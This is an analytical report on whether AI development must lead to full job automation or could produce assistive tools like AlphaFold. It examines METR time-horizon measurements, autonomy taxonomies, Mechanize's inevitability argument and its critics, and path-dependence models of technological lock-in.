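# Must AI Replace People, or Can It Be Built as Tools? End-to-End Automation and the AlphaFold Alternative

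## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) can be used for work in two ways. A program is a tool when a person, such as a scientist, uses it to get an answer or perform a bounded operation and then decides what to do next. Alternatively, a manager may give a system a goal and get back a finished result, with the system doing every step in between. If the system does this for a whole job, leaving no step to a person, it is end-to-end automation. Here, a job is a bundle of tasks for which someone is responsible, and a task is one step of the work. A machine can therefore automate many tasks without automating any job completely.

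Several of the largest AI companies aim to build systems that can carry out whole jobs over long periods. Critics answer that the same money and talent could go into scientific and assistive tools instead. Their usual example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

### Three claims

The debate involves three claims that people often accept or reject together. The inevitability claim is that AI development must end in the full automation of jobs, because physical constraints and competition determine which technologies get built, whatever anyone prefers. Philosophers of technology call this view technological determinism. The path-dependence claim is that the present direction grew out of early events and choices, and that a different start could have led to a different lasting result. The tools claim is a value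 judgement that it would be better for people if developers built AI mainly as tools.

The inevitability and path-dependence claims contradict each other only when both are about the same outcome. Someone can consistently hold that every plausible history ends in full automation and that early choices affect only when it happens and who owns the systems. Someone can also reject both claims and hold that nothing forces firms to automate and no early choice has locked them in, so they can change direction in any year.

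Neither claim settles whether tools would be better. Someone who expects full automation may welcome it or dread it. A historian who traces the present direction to accidents of funding may think those accidents were fortunate. And someone who is sure that tools would be better may still think it is too late to change direction, because switching now costs too much for any single company (economists call this lock-in).

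Strong evidence for one claim can be nearly irrelevant to another. If AlphaFold has done a great deal of good, that supports the tools claim but barely affects the inevitability claim. Similarly, proof that competition pushes firms towards automation would not show that automation is desirable.

### The stated aim, and an older one

The best-known statement of the companies' goal comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance at paid work, and "highly autonomous" excludes systems that do well only when a person operates them. The definition concerns what the systems can do, so an employer could still keep slower human staff. But a company that reached this goal would have made replacement possible in most occupations,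 which a goal of assisting people would not require.

*Retiring “AGI”* says that in the 2000s the term meant a machine with human-like generality, able to learn new tasks and carry knowledge from one field to another, but that most companies now use it to mean the automation of valuable work. The essay treats these as separate goals that need different technology. This report concerns only economic automation, and a system could take over an accountant's job without having a mind like an accountant's.

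Publications from inside the industry show fairly clearly that the aim is widely shared. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. OpenAI has applied the aim to its own work, stating in *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, that it wants to safely build an automated AI researcher.

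Elsewhere OpenAI writes that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". In the same passage it predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. These statements are compatible only if the human role is limited. Even end-to-end automation starts with a goal that somebody supplies, so a person who sets the goal and receives the result can still lose the job in between.

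An older aim left people much more to do. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. In the spring and summer of 1957 he had recorded what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that this was a sample of one, and hoped that he was not typical.

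Licklider distinguished this partnership from large computer-centred systems of his day in which the remaining operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He wrote that such systems had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". The distinction is easy to miss because a partnership and an unfinished automation can divide labour in the same way on a given day, even though they differ in what the designers will do next.

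Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. Before then, he expected people to use the partnership for perhaps 15 years, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He thus held something close to the inevitability claim and a version of the tools claim, and saw no conflict between them.

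### How training on long tasks produces agents

The current alternative to Licklider's ideal is the agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions itself. Developers build agents from language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, in two stages.

First they place the model inside another program, usually called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model access to tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and it runs a loop in which the model produces a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. Without this loop, the model only takes in and produces text. *Retiring “AGI”* rightly stresses that people write the loop and grant its permissions.

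The other stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the developer's software adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. The system makes many attempts, each a long series of commands. An automatic checker scores the end result, and the training software makes the series that earned a reward more probable. Nobody prescribes the intermediate steps. On a short task, this rewards little more than a good answer. On a long task, almost every attempt contains mistakes, so the attempts that succeed tend to be those in which the system tested its work, dropped failing approaches and returned to the goal. Training on long tasks therefore strengthens the habits that let a system work without supervision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits this account, since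 it attributes the growth in the length of tasks that systems can complete mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

Developers have a reason to train this way that is unrelated to wages. High-quality training text may run short, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could make up the shortage by learning from data they generate through their own interactions. However, this method needs a way to check results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, states that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can verify success, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

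### How long a task can be

The standard measure of this progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records their times. It runs each agent on the same tasks, six times apiece, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

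chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* reflects how quickly success falls off as tasks lengthen, and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve stands at 80%. A horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It is not the time for which an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

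Progress on this measure has been very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

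METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but work that calls for judgement lagged behind coding. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

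The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of time mean equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

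Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. The main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to these, but that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. It estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

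An eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to a working day, as METR itself says. The human times METR uses resemble those of a new employee or freelance contractor, who lacks an experienced worker's context. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, while most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no algorithm can score.

Figures from inside the companies support the warning. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Both figures are rough, because he adjusted the OpenAI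 figure in the agents' favour to account for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and the Google figure covers a single period. These limitations are too small to explain the gap between his figures and the four hours on METR's chart.

The same data show that agents are still improving. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research there advances mainly with the help of AI and seldom through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the staff's account closely. For now, both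 companies appear to use AI more to assist people than to replace them, though OpenAI, at least, aims to go further.

### Four properties inside the word "tool"

To call a system a tool is to make up to four statements about it, and they can be true or false separately.

- **Scope.** A narrow system handles one kind of problem, a general one many kinds.
- **Autonomy.** This is the share of the decisions along the way that the system makes without a person.
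- **Horizon.** This is the length of work that it can carry through unaided.
- **Effect on labour.** A technology substitutes for labour if it lowers the demand for it, and complements labour if it raises that demand.

Scope, autonomy and horizon describe the machine and how its owner has set it up. Its effect on labour also depends on wages, customers and how an employer reorganises the work, so it can't be inferred from the design alone.

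In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. A system that lacks at least one of the three can count as what he calls Tool AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples with one property each: an auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable within a narrow field. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, but he proposes prohibiting only those with all three. He likens Tool AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and does not claim that tools are inherently safe.

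Aguirre also asks for meaningful human control, by which he means that people stay closely involved and make the key decisions themselves, and that any autonomy the system has comes with guaranteed limits. An AI system can meet all of these requirements and still put people out of work. Aguirre acknowledges that he thinks huge displacement of labour is probable over a period of years even without AGI, though far fewer jobs would go to AI agents wholesale. He defines Tool AI by safety and control, and does not promise that it would protect employment.

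The other scheme concerns autonomy alone and divides it more finely. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action may not always have the same result. They grade systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model processes an input and has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, its output selects which branch of the program runs. At the third, people decide which functions the program performs and the model determines how. At the fourth, a multi-step agent selects which functions to use, when and how, from a set that people have supplied, and also determines whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and control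 has passed to the system. The researchers oppose only this last level, and think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

They treat the replacement of workers separately, listing it as a risk of assistiveness alongside the benefits of helpful agents. They also hold that assistiveness grows with autonomy. More autonomy can therefore make a system both a better assistant and a better substitute for workers, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to get AI that complements workers by limiting its autonomy.

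Five familiar systems show how far the four properties can separate.

| System | Scope | Autonomy | Horizon | Effect on labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Low: returns a prediction on request | A single operation | Automates a task; the scientist keeps the job |
| Go program | Narrow | High within the game | One game | Slight |
| Chatbot | General | Low: answers when asked | Usually one reply | Either, depending on use |
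| Coding agent | Fairly general | High within its permissions | Minutes to hours, by task and required reliability | Substitutes for tasks; effect on jobs unsettled |
| Driverless taxi | Narrow | High on the road | One trip | Substitutes for the driver |

The self-driving taxi is the hardest case for the view that narrow systems are harmless to workers, because it can only drive and still replaces the driver. It also does not need a long time horizon. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning a day of taxi driving is a short task repeated. A narrow system with a modest time horizon can automate a job made up of short, similar, separable tasks, but not research or management, where each step depends on earlier ones.

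AlphaFold resembles the taxi in scope, but its task makes up a smaller part of the job. A biologist who receives a predicted structure still has to decide which protein is worth studying, whether to trust the prediction and which experiment to run next, whereas driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's job. AlphaFold also shows why horizon and autonomy need separate columns. A good prediction may save months of laboratory work, so the horizon is long when measured in human time, but the program takes no series of actions in the world and pursues no further goal after it returns its answer.

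The Go program is autonomous in that it selects every move, but it can act only within the game. This is why Keep the Future Human's *Introduction* can list programs that win at Go among the achievements of narrow AI, and why hardly anyone fears that they will take people's jobs.

A chatbot is general, but it can remain a tool as long as its user directs the work. Scientists already use chatbots this way. OpenAI (2026), analysing a sample of ChatGPT conversations, estimated that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025. Message counts don't measure the quality of the science, but this use does show that a tool doesn't have to be narrow. The term "assistive AI" therefore means AI, narrow or general, that a person uses while still directing the job. Yet an employer could give the same chatbot to half of a customer-service team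 and dismiss the other half.

The coding agent is harder to classify because control over a program is different from control over a job. It can reach the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it writes and runs new code, even if a programmer reads every line before release. A driverless taxi that writes no code would rank lower, even though it has completely replaced its driver.

The critics object to systems that combine general scope, high autonomy and the ability to do long jobs that can't be split into short tasks, and that are meant to replace the people who now do those jobs. Few of them would ban chatbots, and hardly anyone in this dispute objects to AlphaFold, which has none of these properties. AlphaFold's record is therefore evidence that a system without them can be very valuable, but we can't tell from it which property causes the harm, or whether giving up only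 one would be enough.

The hardest systems to classify are general ones that have some autonomy but work under a person's direction, as coding agents mostly do at OpenAI and Anthropic today. A critic of end-to-end automation can cite these agents as the alternative already in use, while a company that wants an automated researcher can see them, in Licklider's terms, as automation that has so far fallen short of its goal.

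## The argument that full automation is inevitable

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, argues bluntly that full automation is inevitable. They call the choice between agents that automate entire jobs and tools that assist people a false one. In their view, agents will come because tools can't match their usefulness, and people can decide only whether to hasten them or to wait while others build them. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may slow but that still reaches the valley floor.

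Their argument has four premises.

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist, and often two people make them independently.
2. Societies that have had no contact converge on the same basic technologies.
3. Efforts to hold a technology back succeed only where good substitutes exist or the payoff is slow.
4. Agents that replace labour offer a large, quick advantage that assistive tools cannot.

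They conclude that somebody will build the agents whatever anyone else decides. The premises about restraint and about agents would support this conclusion without the history of invention. That history makes it plausible, more broadly, that civilisation has little control over its technology. A critic could refute most of it without refuting the case about AI.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its launch announcement, reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*, describes a business that produces simulated workplaces, tests and training data that will "enable the full automation of the economy". AI agents would practise in the simulated workplaces by reinforcement learning. The announcement measures the potential market by wages, which it puts at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The essay itself ends by inviting software engineers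 to apply for jobs at the company.

*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's point-by-point reply, argues that Mechanize calls full automation inevitable to help it recruit. Drago writes that skilled researchers are scarce, and that nobody who thought an outcome was inevitable would need to work for it. The second point is weak, because a founder can believe the outcome is fixed and still profit from arriving first. Drago has an interest too, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to augment people. However, one participant in an online discussion of the Mechanize essay recalled that the company's founders had held similar views well before they started it.

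### Inventions made twice

Barnett and his co-authors offer three main examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. They also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" in science.

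These inventors didn't know of each other's work, but they had learned much the same science. Hall and Héroult, for example, could both draw on the same published chemistry and recent improvements in electric generators. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that an invention is hard to prevent once the knowledge behind it exists, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge had to develop in that direction. Merton was also writing about science, where two researchers may be looking for a single fact, while engineers usually have more than one workable design to choose from.

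The examples are also all inventions that somebody made. Suppose that many inventions are possible in a given decade, that each has on average one successful inventor, and that inventors work independently. The number of inventors per invention then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so 37% of the possible inventions have no inventor, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. A historian of that decade, with no record of the inventions that nobody made, would find that about four in ten of the recorded inventions had more than one inventor, and might well conclude that invention was close to automatic.

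In some cases, it later becomes clear that people could have built something but didn't. Drago points to the geared device the Greeks used to track the heavens in the second century BC, since nobody built machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century. A defender of the premise could answer that an invention's prerequisites include customers who want it. But if the list of prerequisites grows until it explains every delay, the premise is reduced to the tautology that inventions appear when everything they require is present.

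Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI itself. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at GPT-4's level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. However, GPT-4 is a general language model that people can use as a chatbot or build into an agent, so its quick arrival is not evidence that agents must win out over tools.

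### The same function, different designs

The evidence for convergence comes mainly from Mexico. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from the Old World for more than 10,000 years, yet like the Spanish they had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, the concept of zero and a tax bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare these similarities to the camera-type eye, which vertebrates and cephalopods evolved separately.

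They also list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently, but Drago has a good counterexample. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people could have pushed barrows and the Incas had llamas. Even if the historians are right, the case doesn't help the essay much, because it would mean that whether a technology is worth adopting depends on local conditions. Governments can change some of those with taxes, subsidies and laws.

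A more general difficulty is that convergence on a function leaves the design open. Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica all developed writing, but their scripts work differently and take very different amounts of time to learn. Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes also differ in their wiring. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina, while in cephalopods they run behind. By analogy, we might expect any advanced society to build machines that do intellectual work, but the Aztec example doesn't help us predict whether those machines will be tools or agents, because that is a question of design.

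The AI companies also can't be treated as isolated societies, because their researchers read the same papers, use similar chips and move from one company to another. If the companies all build agents, they may have found the only efficient solution, or they may be copying each other.

### When restraint has worked

The argument depends more on its premise about restraint. Barnett and colleagues grant that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but say that this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues discount the apparent counterexample of human cloning because any competitive advantage would take many decades to arrive and the technique has been feasible for only about a generation. They also cite three failed attempts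 at control: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

None of the governments in these three failures tried to do without the technology. The monarchies wanted to control what printers published, and Britain and the United States wanted to keep a useful thing to themselves. Stopping a technology from spreading is probably harder than not developing it because, as *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues, innovation needs wealth, educated workers, capital and the rule of law all at once, whereas a country that copies already has the design and can see the benefits. Even so, some attempts to stop the spread have lasted. A commenter on the essay cites silk, over which China kept a near-monopoly in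 the West from about 100 BCE until some time between 200 and 600 CE, although anyone who broke it stood to become rich. But the commenter admits that such control was a different task then.

Drago's main objection is that nobody could refute the premise, because an advantage can be called decisive whenever people developed the technology and not decisive whenever they held back. The objection is fair if we judge the advantage afterwards, but much weaker if we set the test beforehand. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, supplies part of such a test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up over harms that would not directly affect that actor. A case would count against Barnett and colleagues only if, in addition, people at the time expected the gain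 to be quick and to come at the expense of rivals, no available substitute could have done the same job, and the restraint lasted longer than a rival would have needed to profit.

The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. Three well-known cases show how hard it is to pass the test.

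In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on safety conditions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Researchers observed the pause, but it was short. Research resumed under the rules and became the basis of the biotechnology industry. Barnett and colleagues could accept this history because they agree that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use.

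Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, has met longer resistance. In its table of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006 to the present, and estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition among scientists has held back even the research. But a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so a country that abstains does not fall behind. The case therefore shows that people can forgo a very valuable technology, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a competitor could gain an advantage by pursuing it.

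Nuclear weapons are the essay's best example, and they meet the condition about rivals. Yet South Africa built six, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. A defender of the premise would reply that the weapons had lost their value to South Africa as the Cold War ended. That may be true, but it is the kind of reply Drago complains about. A defender would find it harder to explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons when many others could have built them, and why the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak.

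I think a weaker version of the premise holds. When a technology promises a large, quick and exclusive advantage, at least one capable party will probably pursue it. That is enough to predict that someone will create agents that can replace workers, but it doesn't justify the essay's further conclusion that virtually all human jobs will disappear. A weapon that only a few states build is a poor precedent for a technology that is supposed to take over every office and workshop.

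### Whether agents have the decisive advantage

Barnett and colleagues support the last premise with the example of cleaning a room. A better vacuum helps a human cleaner, but that person still has to be in the room. An autonomous humanoid robot could clean the room without anyone there, so a manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They hold that the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

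The example shows that the user's time limits a tool's output. This limit will matter most where labour is scarce or slow to train. Whether removing it is profitable depends on what the robot costs, how often it fails and who is responsible for the damage, but the essay does not compare these costs.

In the argument about nations, the authors switch from comparing AI agents with AI tools to comparing adoption of AI with refusal. They say that rapid growth from advanced AI would leave any nation that refused to adopt AI far behind. But a country that used AI tools in every laboratory and hospital would have adopted AI. The relevant comparison is between that country and one that uses agents. The gap between them could be large or small, and the essay does not estimate it.

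The advantage also has to come quickly, or AI would fall under the exception that Mechanize's founders make for cloning. They concede that AI will augment workers in the short run because its abilities are limited. When they launched the company, they similarly described the models of the time as unreliable and unable to carry out long-term plans without going astray. On a podcast discussed in *You Better Mechanize*, Besiroglu and Erdil said they did not expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040–2045. That is a long wait, but firms can earn money from each task they automate along the way, which gives them an incentive to continue. A cloned child, by contrast, produces no economic return for about twenty years.

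### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, set out the most defensible version of determinism in 2015 under the name "military–economic adaptationism". It does not claim that inventions arrive in a fixed order. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled an old argument against determinism, that a technology merely opens a door, and answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

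The mechanism resembles natural selection. Many groups may ignore a new technology at first. Then one group uses it to become richer or stronger, and the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Eventually, most of the surviving groups use the technology. This can happen even if every group would have preferred that none of them adopt it.

Many scholars of technology consider determinism discredited. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that their field has conclusively rejected it, but they define it as the view that technology alone shapes society. Dafoe's argument doesn't depend on that view, because the mechanism he describes is rivalry between societies. He also accepts that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one company over five years will find that people had many choices, while someone who compares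 continents over several centuries may find that competition eliminated most of them.

If Dafoe is right, a company or country that gives up agents on its own is in a weak position whenever agents bring a decisive advantage, however good its intentions. Competition also gives a reason to doubt that the outcome will be pleasant, because a technology can win without making people's lives better. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, expresses worry about AI for this reason. Governments that no longer need their citizens' labour would have less cause to treat them well.

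Selection can only choose among designs that somebody has built, so it can't show that agents would beat tools that nobody has yet tried to develop. It acts on work that affects wealth or military power, so a country could leave much of its childcare or teaching to people without inviting conquest. The argument also doesn't predict when full automation would happen, and it is weaker if competitors can hold one another to limits. A contributor to a debate on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, summarises the usual doubts that they can. A ban on AI would be difficult to negotiate, monitor and enforce, and a developer who held back might just leave the field to less scrupulous ones. But the contributor suggests that the historical record of restraint makes this view too pessimistic.

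Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how AI could gradually disempower people, argues that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at acting as a whole. He says a civilisation able to form intentions could choose among the available technologies. A critic in the same discussion replied that such a change might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem would arrive in 10 to 50. On present evidence the critic's argument is stronger, because Kulveit names coordination technology as the means but doesn't show that it could work in time. A narrower agreement among the few companies and governments able to build the most advanced systems would require much less than a change in how civilisation acts.

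### How long a delay has to last

Barnett and colleagues treat delay as a minor concession because they expect full automation to happen eventually. But when it happens can matter as much to people as whether it does. If Besiroglu and Erdil's estimate of 2040–2045 is right, a delay of 25 years would move full automation of remote work to 2065–2070. Someone who started work in 2025 at the age of 22 would then be between 62 and 67, and could have worked for almost an entire career before full automation. In the case of cloning, the essay dismisses a delay of the same length, one generation, as too short to tell us much.

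Other purposes need different lengths of time. A few years might be enough to extend unemployment insurance or retrain a profession. Spreading ownership of automated firms, so that people without wages have another income, would probably take decades. If nobody used the delay for any such purpose, it would only postpone the same disruption.

Even if full automation is inevitable, how it happens matters as well as when. *Water Above the Ocean* compares AI to the end of British rule, which it presents as inevitable. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The paper also considers the harm of going slowly, including deaths that earlier medicines and self-driving cars would have prevented. That harm is serious wherever delay holds back those technologies, but self-driving cars do not depend on automating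 every other job.

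## The argument that the present direction is path dependent

Competition can favour a technology because it is better or because it got ahead early. According to the path-dependence claim, firms build agents today partly because of where money, customers and attention happened to go some years ago, and tools could be much stronger by now if they had received more of these.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

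The standard model of this process comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and each choose one. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable with every person who adopts it, so a newcomer weighs personal preference against the number of people who have already adopted each technology.

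Suppose a newcomer prefers B by a margin of *d*, and gains *s* from each earlier adopter of the chosen technology. The newcomer switches to A when

*s* × (A's lead in adopters) > *d*, that is, when A's lead > *d*/*s*.

If *d* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, the newcomer switches once A leads by more than 20. At a lead of 21, everyone who arrives chooses A, including people who would otherwise have preferred B, so the lead can only grow, which is called lock-in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that Arthur proved lock-in eventually happens whenever returns increase with adoption. He also pointed out that the order in which people arrive influences the outcome.

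Until then the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. If the people who prefer A also switch when B leads by more than 20, the two technologies start with equal chances, and lock-in takes an average of 441 adopters (21 squared). But if A gets seven ahead early on, its chance of winning rises to two in three. Without a gain from adoption (*s* = 0), nobody would switch, early luck would average out, and each technology would keep about half the market.

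With slightly different numbers, the worse technology can win. If the people who prefer A do so by a margin of only 2 and gain 0.1 from each earlier adopter, they still switch at a lead of 20, so A and B remain equally likely to win. But each person who prefers B loses 10 if A wins, while each person who prefers A loses only 2 if B wins. A is therefore the worse result, and the market reaches it half the time even though no individual has made a mistake.

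The timing of a policy also matters. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 brings a person who prefers B back to it, but when A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 40. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such a path, and that expectations can make the problem worse. People who expect A to win will count its future users as well as its present ones, so they will switch to it sooner.

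The model shows what increasing returns can do, but not which technologies have them. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a company if more of the connecting lines use it. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a gauge, since a law firm gains little when another firm chooses agents over tools. If agents have increasing returns, those returns probably come from production, where developers learn from each system they build and use the income to build the next.

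### Keyboards, reactors and machine tools

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned the layout on early typewriters, employers bought machines that typists could use, and new typists learned the layout employers already had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet almost nobody switched.

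Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study was badly controlled and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 study for the US government, retrained typists needed more than 25 days of practice to recover their old speed, and then improved more slowly than typists who practised on QWERTY. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote the first version of his model, still describes QWERTY as less efficient than the alternatives, but the evidence for this is weak.

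Both sides of the QWERTY debate agree that the layout got ahead early and stayed there, but they disagree about whether anyone lost much by it. A critic of AI agents therefore has to show separately that an early lead caused the present direction and that another direction would have been better. Keyboards are also a poor parallel for AI in one respect, because they depend on a skill that millions of typists share, while one company can use agents and another can use tools without much inconvenience to either.

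Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AI because a few large organisations made the decisions. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact submarine reactor quickly. When the American government then hurried to build a civilian power station, manufacturers had the most experience with light water. They sold early plants at fixed prices, took losses on them, and learned from each one. Other countries bought the design with the longest record.

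Cowan argued that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better with the same investment, but nobody can be sure because they never received it. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada went on building heavy-water reactors and Britain ran gas-cooled ones for decades. If the case is a guide to AI, an early customer's needs can set the direction for later customers who want something else. Software companies, whose programmers were among the first heavy users of AI agents, may have influenced AI as the Navy influenced reactors. As with reactors, comparing today's agents with today's tools would mostly show which had received more investment.

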